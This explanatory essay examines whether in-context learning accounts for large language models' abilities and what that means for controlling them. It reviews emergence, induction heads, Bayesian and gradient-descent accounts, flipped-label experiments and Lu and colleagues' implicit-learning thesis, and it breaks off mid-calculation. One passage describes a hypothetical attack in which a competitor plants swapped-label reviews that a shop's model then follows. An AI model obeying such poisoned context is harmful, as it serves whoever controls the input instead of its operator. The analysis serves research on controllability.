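# Whether in-context learning explains what large language models can do, and what that would mean for controlling them

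## How language models are trained and prompted, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models can translate a sentence, add two numbers or explain a joke, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks into them, and researchers disagree about why they can.

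In 2023 Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath published *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* In-context learning means doing a task by following examples placed in the model's input. The group argued that this ability, together with memory and skill with language, explains both what models can do and where they fail, and that models show no reasoning abilities that emerge as they get larger. They concluded that users can control such models and deploy them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities or a threat to human existence.

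### From next-token prediction to a chatbot

Developers start with a very large amount of text. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the actual next token got a low probability, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable in the same context. *Frontier AI*, a 2023 discussion paper from the UK government, reports that the predictions are random at first, but that by the end the model is significantly better than people at guessing the next word of a randomly chosen document. This stage is called pretraining, and a pretrained model with no later training on instructions or rewards is called a base model.

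Tayyar Madabushi argues in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that guessing the next word teaches a model more than spelling and style. To write the next step of a recipe well, for example, a system needs some grasp of the dish, the ingredients and the steps already taken, and a model faces the same demand across the whole internet. Tayyar Madabushi works at Bath and belongs to the group behind the 2023 paper, so the sceptics in this dispute do not deny that pretraining teaches a model a great deal.

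But a base model continues text, so it may extend a question instead of answering it. In January 2022, OpenAI compared GPT-3, its base model from 2020, with InstructGPT, a version that had received further training. In one example, reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University, the prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. InstructGPT produced one simple sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

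GPT-3 was doing the job it was built for, which was to predict what text comes next. A line like that one could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said the model was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the prompt had appeared on a random webpage.

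*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got from the first kind of output to the second. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses. This is called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 generated responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted GPT-3's weights towards responses that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining.

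Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3 at the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. But these preference rates measure how much people like the answers, not whether the extra training taught the model new abilities or only made existing abilities easier to use.

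OpenAI leaned towards the second reading. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests thinking of the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts, since the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Some of the observations in Ouyang and colleagues fit this. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code from a plain instruction, though such instructions were very rare in its tuning data, and GPT-3 could do the same task if the user prompted it more carefully. Lu and colleagues broadly accept that tuning draws on something the model already has, but dispute whether that is a capacity to reason or a capacity to follow examples.

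The 2% figure is from 2022. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking a mathematical answer or running code rather than from human preferences. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. An argument about what instruction tuning did to GPT-3 therefore does not necessarily apply to a 2026 model.

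### Prompting with and without examples

The standard names for ways of prompting come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the usual illustration, in which the line "Translate English to French:" is followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow, and the model has to supply the French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, such as "bread" with "pain" after the arrow. A few-shot prompt adds several. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, because that many fit in GPT-3's context window, the most text it could take in at once.

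Examples in a prompt change the text from which a model computes its next token, but not the model's weights. A model that has just worked through fifty translation examples is therefore unchanged when the next user's prompt arrives.

Examples still improved GPT-3's performance. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples are unlikely to contain the answer to the new question, so most of the gain presumably comes from showing the model what kind of answer is wanted. Brown and colleagues also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often widened as models grew.

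The phrase "in-context learning" has a looser and a stricter use, and the difference matters to the dispute. Brown and colleagues applied it to prompts with an instruction, examples or both. Lu and colleagues reserve it for prompts with examples, and argue that an instruction-tuned model indirectly uses the same mechanism when it is given a plain instruction. The stricter use makes their thesis a substantive claim that could turn out false, whereas under the looser use it would be close to a truism, since a model that follows an instruction is responding to its context.

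### Emergent abilities

By 2020 researchers knew that a language model's error in next-token prediction falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Such curves, called scaling laws, hold over many orders of magnitude. Performance on particular tasks looked much less regular.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that one therefore cannot predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly, but in the typical graph they describe, performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it.

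One of their examples is an arithmetic test that combined addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers with multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero as the computing power used in training rose by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, but its scores jumped only at 68 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by 2025, models trained to write out their reasoning had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist. The question of how anyone could have predicted the jump in arithmetic scores remains.

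Wei and colleagues describe a second case, in which specialists did not foresee an ability that appeared with scale. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, given one example, did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected the design of the model or its training objective and proposed a different architecture. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type as GPT-3, passed the test once it had 540 billion parameters. A larger model of the same type was enough, although it would have been reasonable to conclude from the GPT-3 results that it would not be.

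Wei and colleagues cautioned that the threshold is not a fixed property of an ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not, perhaps because it had better training data. Wei and colleagues also noted that all-or-nothing scoring might make gradual improvement look sudden, an objection that other researchers soon expanded into a full critique. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still repeats their definition and describes the suddenness as contested.

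The Darmstadt and Bath group built their case on how the models had been prompted and tuned, which had attracted less notice. The main examples in Wei and colleagues, including arithmetic and Word in Context, came from prompts that contained worked examples. Several of the others depended on special prompts or on instruction tuning. So when a large model succeeded where a small one failed, the graphs alone cannot show whether it had acquired arithmetic or had become better at picking up a task from examples.

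Emergence became more than a technical curiosity because abilities that appear suddenly could be more dangerous than three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the hypothetical example of models that suddenly become able, at a certain scale, to find and exploit critical flaws in software. Nobody would have trained them to do this, so people might not be testing for it, and the previous, slightly smaller model would have shown no sign of it. If the ability developed gradually, there would at least be time to prepare.

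Testing after training does not remove the worry, because tests can reveal an ability but can hardly rule one out. CSET points to the discovery that asking a model to "think step by step" makes it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. An evaluator who tested the model before this discovery would have underrated it. An ability that a model has but that no prompt has yet revealed is called a latent ability.

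These concerns soon reached politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, to interrupt what it described as a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which attributes the risks of advanced AI partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The UK government's discussion paper for the summit also cited the Darmstadt and Bath work as part of the evidence that models often solve complex problems with overly simple rules of thumb.

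### Two questions

Lu and colleagues' argument connects two questions. The first is whether in-context learning, together with memory and linguistic skill, accounts for what language models can do. Experiments on models can provide direct evidence about this. The second is whether models would be controllable if it did, meaning how far the people responsible for a model could determine what it does.

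If a model can only do what its prompt lays out for it, then it seems that whoever writes the prompt controls the model, and that no ability can appear unless someone asks for it. Other researchers have found that models will follow the examples in a prompt even when someone has reversed the labels. After enough happy reviews marked "negative", for example, the model marks the next happy review "negative" as well. Lu and colleagues cite this finding as a sign of how much control in-context learning gives.

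Suppose, however, that a shop uses a model to sort customer reviews, and its software fills the prompt with recent reviews and their labels from the shop's website. A competitor posts reviews there with the labels swapped. The model follows the examples, as it always does, and sorts the shop's reviews the wrong way round. In-context learning fully explains this, so the answer to the first question is yes. Yet the competitor, rather than the shop, determined what the model did by supplying part of the context.

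Predictability, or how well people can foresee a model's behaviour, is also a separate matter. An engineer who knew about the swapped labels could have predicted every mistake in the shop's results without being able to prevent any of them. And if in-context learning does not explain what models can do, that would not settle whether people can control them. A model might reason in ways that no set of examples explains and still stop whenever its operators tell it to.

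## What in-context learning is

How much in-context learning explains depends on whether the term covers only learning from examples, as Lu and colleagues use it, or something broader. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) formally defines the narrow sense. For a task f, such as translating English into French, the prompt contains a few inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, each followed by its correct answer f(x₁), f(x₂), f(x₃), and then a new input without an answer. A model learns in context if it can then perform f on the new input while its weights stay fixed.

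Other researchers use the term much more broadly. Text becomes easier to predict the more of it a model has already processed, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use this to define a measure of in-context learning. Their measure is the model's prediction error at the 500th token minus its error at the 50th. Anything earlier in the text that helps prediction counts, whether it is a worked example, an instruction or a character's name. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, use a similarly broad definition, which includes any prediction that requires the model to recover a pattern of tokens from the context and use it. Tayyar Madabushi is a co-author of that paper too, so people on the same side of the dispute use both the narrow and the broad definitions.

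Suppose someone gives a model the statement of a theorem, with no examples, and the model writes a correct proof. Under the broad definition, this is in-context learning because the model used the statement, but so is almost any answer to a prompt. The proof counts against the thesis under the narrow definition, unless Lu and colleagues can show that the model used the same machinery it uses for examples.

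*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) offers a newer version of the thesis, called context-directed extrapolation. On this view, models extend patterns from their training data, or priors, and the prompt determines which ones apply. Base models need examples in the prompt for this, while an instruction can be enough for instruction-tuned models. According to the paper, evidence against the view would be a model that still applies a rule correctly after testers have changed the prompt so that no prior could help. The paper's claims cover only text-only models, not agents or models with tools.

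### A sum with a hidden rule

Bonial and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Both answers in the prompt are one more than the correct sum. Meta's LLaMA 3 70B Base continues with 12, so it has apparently picked up the rule a + b + 1.

But infinitely many rules fit the two examples. One is to take five thirds of the second number, since five thirds of 3 is 5 and five thirds of 12 is 20. That rule would make the last answer 5. People find 12 obvious because they read a plus sign as addition and regard "add one more" as a small change to it. The model presumably gets the same leaning from its training text. The examples rule out ordinary addition, and this leaning, or prior, largely determines the choice among the rules that still fit.

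"Learning" therefore covers tasks that take very different amounts of information from the prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a review of the field, separate identifying a familiar routine, combining known relations and teaching an unfamiliar rule. The distinction carries over to text:

- **Recognising a familiar task.** A model that already knows French sees a few English words with their French equivalents. The pairs only need to indicate that translation is wanted.
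- **Combining familiar rules.** In the hidden-rule sum, the model knows how to add and how to add one. The prompt has to show that it should do both.
- **Inferring an unfamiliar rule.** The model has no stored version of the rule and cannot easily assemble one, so the examples must supply it.

If models could only recognise familiar tasks, their training data would nearly set the limit on what they can do, but if they can infer unfamiliar rules, anyone who writes a prompt can teach them something new. Evidence that a model "learned in context" therefore does little to settle this dispute unless it shows which of the two the model did.

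It is hard to test models on unfamiliar rules, because almost any natural task may have appeared in the training data. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by using random tokens. In one of their tasks, each example is a row of four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position, and the model has to work out which position. Pythia-12B, the largest in a family of open base models, was right 90% of the time when the answer was the last token and 78% when it was the first. It was right only 22% of the time for the second token and 30% for the third, where picking one of the four at random would give 25%. Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat better on those two positions, at 40% and 34%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, but the results show that a model can do well on one version of a rule and much worse on another that looks no harder to a person.

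### How a model continues a pattern

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a mechanism for much of this behaviour. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation at the current one. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. Two heads in different layers produce the next word:

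1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in the identity of the token just before. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" preceded it.
2. At the final "cat", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the information stored at earlier positions. It finds a match at "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" forward, which makes "sat" more probable as the next token.

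The later head is called an induction head. Together, the two heads complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. A single-layer model cannot do this, because the later head needs the earlier head's output.

Sorting film reviews by sentiment takes more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads can also match text that is similar but not identical. If an earlier happy review was followed by the label "positive", a new happy review would be similar enough to make that label likely again. They examined 34 transformers during training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning improved most. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, disabling the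 heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

As the paper states, the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirms that in small transformers the heads formed just as the error suddenly dropped. But Niu and colleagues cite later work on larger models in which few-shot performance depends mostly on a different set of heads, which develop out of induction heads.

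Olsson and colleagues wrote that the copying rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues tested this by giving models a random string of tokens, then random filler, then the string again without its last token. Since the strings were random, the models could not have memorised them. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters still supplied the missing token more than 98% of the time when the string was ten tokens long. This is strong evidence that in-context learning goes beyond recall.

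They then repeated the test with rarer tokens. Counting every token in the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used each token's place in the tokenizer's vocabulary as a stand-in for its frequency. Tokenizers add common character sequences to the vocabulary first, so later tokens are usually rarer. Accuracy was lower for later tokens, with a correlation of about -0.7 in most of the models. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed only early in training, and it was about the same size in larger and smaller models.

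Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a fully general algorithm, and that it remains tied to the statistics of the training data. They seem right that it is not memorisation. Their claim that it is not a fully general algorithm is less certain, since a general procedure can also fail on poor inputs. A model may apply the same procedure to every token but do worse on rare ones because it represents them more weakly. Either way, the dependence on training data counts against the idea that a prompt can teach a model any pattern equally easily. Niu and colleagues also conjecture that there is an upper limit on what in-context learning can achieve, but experiments on copying in models of up to 12 billion parameters cannot show where such a limit would lie.

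### What happens when the labels are wrong

The hidden-rule sum combines the influence of the examples with that of the prior. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by researchers at Google, separates the two by changing the labels. The researchers used seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or negative, and usually gave the model 16 examples of each class.

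One version of the experiment swapped the labels in the prompt, so that the examples contradicted what the words mean. It still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swapped examples got a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label swapped, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level of guessing, which means they stopped using the labels' usual meanings but didn't adopt the swapped ones.

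In another version, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which carry no relevant meaning, so the model had to learn from the examples which label went with which group. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the one with 540 billion did well. Even here the model relied on what it already knew. In the review task, for example, it had to learn that "foo" stands for negative reviews, but it could already tell a negative review from a positive one.

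The result for instruction tuning is a problem for anyone who hopes to control models through examples. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning the labels "foo" and "bar". But with swapped labels, its accuracy never fell below chance, while PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Tuning apparently strengthened the model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than its ability to learn from examples. This is not true of every tuned model, since text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, did follow swapped labels.

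Bonial and colleagues write that in-context learning "continues to be effective" after the labels are flipped. The Google results support this only for some large models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. Examples can shift a model's predictions away from its prior, but often only partly.

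### Choosing among familiar tasks

One explanation treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means starting with some degree of belief in each hypothesis and adjusting it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then continues "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. "Brilliant" would also be good English, but the first two sentences suggest that the topic is nationality.

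Xie and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, which shapes the text. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept. Given a prompt, it does the same:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The formula takes the output that each possible concept would lead to and weights it by how probable the concept is given the prompt. The integral sign means the results are added up. As examples accumulate, the weight shifts towards the concept that fits them best. If each example is half as likely under a rival concept as under the correct one, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of 1,024.

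The hidden-rule sum illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose a model initially gives ordinary addition 1,000 times the probability of a + b + 1, and a writer doing ordinary addition gets an answer exactly one too high once in 100 sums. After "1 + 3 = 5", ordinary addition is still favored by 10 to 1, and after "7 + 12 = 20", a + b + 1 is favored by 10 to 1. A stronger prior would take more examples to overcome, which may be part of why some models kept using the normal meaning of labels.

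The proof that this selection succeeds assumes, among other things, that the correct concept is already among those that generate the training data. The theory therefore explains how a model recognises a familiar task, or a combination of tasks if combinations count as concepts, but not how it could infer a rule from outside that set. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents and found that in-context learning depended on the documents having hidden concepts. But larger models learned better in context than smaller ones even when both predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain.

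*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that remains because the prompt is short. This uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer, whichever model is used. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian description from toy settings to large models.

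Real models do not fit the Bayesian description exactly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. The property requires a learner's current forecast to equal the average forecast it expects to make after one more observation. For example, a forecaster who expects to be more optimistic tomorrow, whatever happens, should already be more optimistic today. So the Bayesian account may roughly describe the answers a model reaches without describing how it calculates them.

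### Learning during a single calculation

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a transformer can do something equivalent with the examples in its prompt, while its own weights stay fixed.

They worked with linear regression, where each answer y comes from multiplying an input x by an unknown matrix W. Given N examples and a current guess at W, one step of gradient descent changes the guess by

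ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where η sets the size of the step and W xᵢ − yᵢ is the error on example i. If the guess starts at zero, the prediction for a new input after one step is (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new). This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. An attention head does much the same thing: it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from those that match.

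Von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a simplified attention layer carry out this step exactly. They then trained such layers on regression problems, each with a new random W, and the layers arrived at an equivalent solution. These small networks had learned a procedure for estimating a new W from examples, rather than memorising any particular one. The researchers add that their findings probably explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

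Shen and colleagues argue that the result does not carry over to real language models, which learn from ordinary text rather than regression problems. The hand-built solution also requires over 99.99% of the entries in certain weight matrices to be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, and the actual matrices have far fewer zeros.

Their simplest argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed noticeably, and more than under two variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. The researchers also compared training the model on the examples with putting them in the prompt. The two methods favoured different next tokens, and prompting usually gave better accuracy. On a news classification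 task, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and reaching 69% took 512 examples.

This is good evidence that in-context learning is not literally equivalent to ordinary training. Some part of a large model could still run a similar procedure, because the researchers could not search every part, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Bonial and colleagues instead conclude from these theories that in-context learning must rely on priors from pretraining, whatever the mechanism. That is true, but a prior can be a stored fact, task or method of learning. Von Oswald's networks relied entirely on their training, yet they could solve regression problems that were not in it. Knowing that a model's abilities all come from its training data is therefore less informative about its limits than it seems.

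### When models memorise and when they generalise

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains to study what makes a network store tasks in some cases and a method in others. A Markov chain moves among a set of states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. An example is a crude weather model in which rain follows rain 70% of the time. The researchers generated K random ten-state chains and trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from them. They then tested the networks on new chains. A network used one of four strategies, depending on K and the length of training.

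| Strategy | How the network predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| Simple generalising | Counts how often each state has occurred in the sequence so far |
| Full generalising | Counts which states have followed the current one in the sequence so far |
| Simple memorising | Uses the frequency of states to identify one of the K training chains, then applies its stored probabilities |
| Full memorising | Identifies the training chain from pairs of neighbouring states, then applies its stored probabilities |

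All the networks began with simple generalising. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to memorise and did poorly on new chains. With more, they switched abruptly to full generalising, which works on any chain, but those with fewer than roughly 7,000 chains began to memorise after enough further training. Above 7,000, the researchers expect full generalising to be permanent. They inferred this threshold from how much longer the networks took to start memorising as the number of chains grew, and a separate estimate put it nearer 5,000.

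The lower threshold depends on which of two circuits develops faster, one that generalises or one that memorises. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the generalising circuit, and rose tenfold when they helped the memorising circuit develop. The upper threshold seems to exist because a small network can store and retrieve only a limited number of chains.

The network uses an induction head when it fully generalises and a different circuit when it fully memorises. The memorising circuit condenses the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When the researchers took this list from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network made predictions for the wrong chain. With a large enough list and enough variety in training, this kind of circuit could also learn to generalise.

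So even in a two-layer network, in-context learning involves more than one mechanism. Recognising a stored task and working out a new one can use different circuits, and the variety of the training data affects which one dominates. The numbers 94 and 7,000 are specific to this setup and do not transfer to language models. The networks generalised to new Markov chains, but every problem they were given was a Markov chain. With a language model trained on much of the internet, it is far harder to tell whether a task is the equivalent of a new chain or a new kind of problem.

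### Learning a language from a book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so a model can have learned very little of it in pretraining. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, along with a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models had some success in both directions but did worse than a person who had learned from the same materials.

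*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the sentences. Translating from a grammar book is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for the strongest kind of in-context learning, in which a model reads an explanation of an unfamiliar system and applies it. It also strains the narrow definition less than it appears to, even though a grammar book is mostly explanation.

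The narrow definition therefore fits this case better than it first appeared to. The models learned mainly from examples, much as they do when translating "cheese" into French, but here the examples also had to supply the vocabulary, so the models were doing more than recognising a familiar task. The finding covers only one language, one book and the models of 2024, so it doesn't show that models cannot learn from explanations. A stronger model might learn more from a chapter on verb endings.

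A model that translates Kalamang with the book in its prompt can no longer do so when the book is removed, so it has not lastingly learned the language. Its weights do hold a lasting ability to pick up vocabulary and sentence patterns from text, which it needs to use the book. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly describe training as slow learning that prepares a network for fast learning later.

How long the fast learning lasts depends on what people build around the model. Huang and colleagues point out that a system can keep new information in its context, in an external store or in its weights, and that this choice determines how long the information persists and what it takes to reset it. A developer can save the grammar book, or the model's own notes on it, and insert them into every later prompt. The system would then seem to users to know Kalamang, even though its weights never changed.

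## The claim that instruction-following is in-context learning in another form

People rarely give a chatbot examples. They type "Translate this into French" or paste in a logic puzzle, and an answer comes back. Any account of language models that rests on learning from examples has to explain this. Lu and colleagues proposed an explanation in four steps:

1. Without examples in the prompt, base models do little better than guessing on reasoning tasks. With examples, they can solve some of them.
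2. Instruction-tuned models can solve a range of such tasks from an instruction alone.
3. Tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into whatever in-context learning needs. The tuned model then solves the task with the same machinery that a base model applies to examples.
4. No separate ability to reason is therefore required. In-context learning, memory and skill with language are enough.

They call this "implicit" in-context learning, and they call the ordinary use of examples "explicit". They wanted to replace the theory that large models have acquired some ability to reason, and that instruction tuning lets people communicate a problem well enough to use that ability.

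### What the examples supply

Bonial and colleagues use a puzzle from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, to illustrate how base models fail. Five books stand on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the grey one, the black book is to the left of the blue one, the blue book is to the left of the grey one, and the purple book is second from the right. The task is to say which book is leftmost. From left to right, the order is black, blue, grey, purple, red, so the answer is black. Base models fail on such puzzles when they get only the question, but can solve them after seeing a few solved puzzles.

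A base model may fail because it cannot work out the order of the books, or because it does not treat the text as a question to answer. GPT-3, for example, continued a request to explain the moon landing with similar requests, but this does not show that it knew nothing about the Moon.

Lu and colleagues reply that a test with examples measures only what a model can do when shown what to do, not what it is inherently capable of. They compare this with training a model on many sentence pairs until it can judge very well whether one sentence follows from the other. Nobody would conclude that this model can reason in general, and it would probably do badly on logic puzzles.

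The comparison is fair for training on a single task, but a few solved puzzles in a prompt provide much less. They can show the model what sort of answer to give, and perhaps suggest a method, but they involve other shelves and books, so they don't contain the order of the books in the new puzzle. The model still needs some way to get from the clues to the correct answer, the black book.

That something need not be reasoning. The black book is the only one that the clues describe solely as being to the left of another book, so a model could pick it without working out the order. The term "in-context learning" covers both possibilities, because it describes when the model succeeds, not how. This is the main weakness in arguing that, because the model needed examples, it did not reason.

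### A multiplication that nobody demonstrated

To explain the implicit version, Lu and colleagues imagine a user who asks ChatGPT, "What is 920214*2939?" On their theory, the model converts the question into something like a prompt with examples:

- 120012 × 5893939 = 707343407268
- 42092 × 2192339 = 92279933188
- 920214 × 2939 =

The model then completes the last line, as a base model would. They call this interpretation "very naive and simplistic". They do not claim that models carry out the conversion explicitly, and leave the mechanism to future work.

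The caveat is necessary because the literal version would be circular. The model would already have to know how to multiply to write out correct products as examples. The examples would also be little help with the new problem, since nobody could work out 2,704,508,946 from the other two answers. They show that the task is multiplication, which was already clear from the user's question.

Without the literal conversion, the theory is more modest and more plausible. An instruction and a set of examples both indicate a task, and a model may well use the same mechanism to respond to either. In the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, for example, either could make the model assign a higher probability to multiplication being the task. But this mechanism selects the task, and the model still has to do the arithmetic. Someone who believes that large models can reason could accept all of this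 and add that the model reasons after selecting the task.

The same difficulty affects an illustration in the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), the press announcement of the published study. Models can answer questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier research attributed this to knowledge of social situations, while the announcement attributes it to in-context learning. A worked example about one dinner party does not show who took offence at a different dinner party, so the model must get that from somewhere else, and knowledge of social situations is an obvious candidate.

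The caveat also makes the theory harder to test. If models wrote examples for themselves, researchers could look for them. An implicit process with an unspecified mechanism produces no examples to find, so the evidence has to come from patterns in what models can and cannot do.

### The experiments

According to a summary of the 2023 preprint, the study covered 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters, 22 tasks and over 1,000 experiments. Earlier work had described 14 of the tasks as emergent. According to the same summary, only two of the 14 still showed emergence once the researchers accounted for the effects of prompting and tuning.

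The number of models later grew. Tom's Guide's *Don't worry AI won't kill off humanity*, a news report on the version published in 2024, gives 20 models, and about $1,500 in fees for using models over the internet. The tasks included keeping track of shuffled objects, making logical deductions and answering questions about physics. One question asked whether a bug or a car accelerates more when the bug hits the windscreen. (The bug does, since the force on both is the same and the bug is far lighter.)

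To account for prompting and tuning, the experiments tested base models without examples. If an ability emerges with scale alone, a large base model should still beat chance on a task where small ones do not. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, report that the experiments covered four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, and that without examples the models did only marginally better than guessing, with two exceptions. These are presumably the two tasks that remained emergent: Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests command of grammar. Both fit the theory, which allows for memory and linguistic skill.

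This is useful evidence about emergence, since the sudden jumps mostly disappeared when the examples did. It is less informative about implicit in-context learning, because the reasoning theory can explain the same results:

| Model and prompt | Typical result | If tuned models use implicit in-context learning | If large models can reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | Close to guessing | The prompt contains nothing to learn from | The prompt fails to convey the task |
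| Base model, examples | Solves a range of tasks | The model learns from the examples | The examples convey the task |
| Tuned model, no examples | Solves a range of tasks | The model turns the instruction into a substitute for examples | The instruction conveys the task |

So Lu and colleagues needed a case where the two theories predict different results, and they looked for one by comparing two very different models.

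### Two models that solve the same tasks

Lu and colleagues compared Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5, with a GPT model that had not been instruction-tuned. Only the GPT model received examples. They counted a task as solved if a model scored above random guessing. They argued that two such different models would be unlikely to solve the same tasks if they were drawing on emergent reasoning. If Flan-T5 was using in-context learning implicitly and the GPT model was using it explicitly, the tasks they solved should overlap considerably. They found such an overlap.

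How surprising is an overlap? Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model solves 8 of the 22 tasks. If the two sets of eight had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of tasks in common would be

8 × 8 / 22 ≈ 2.9

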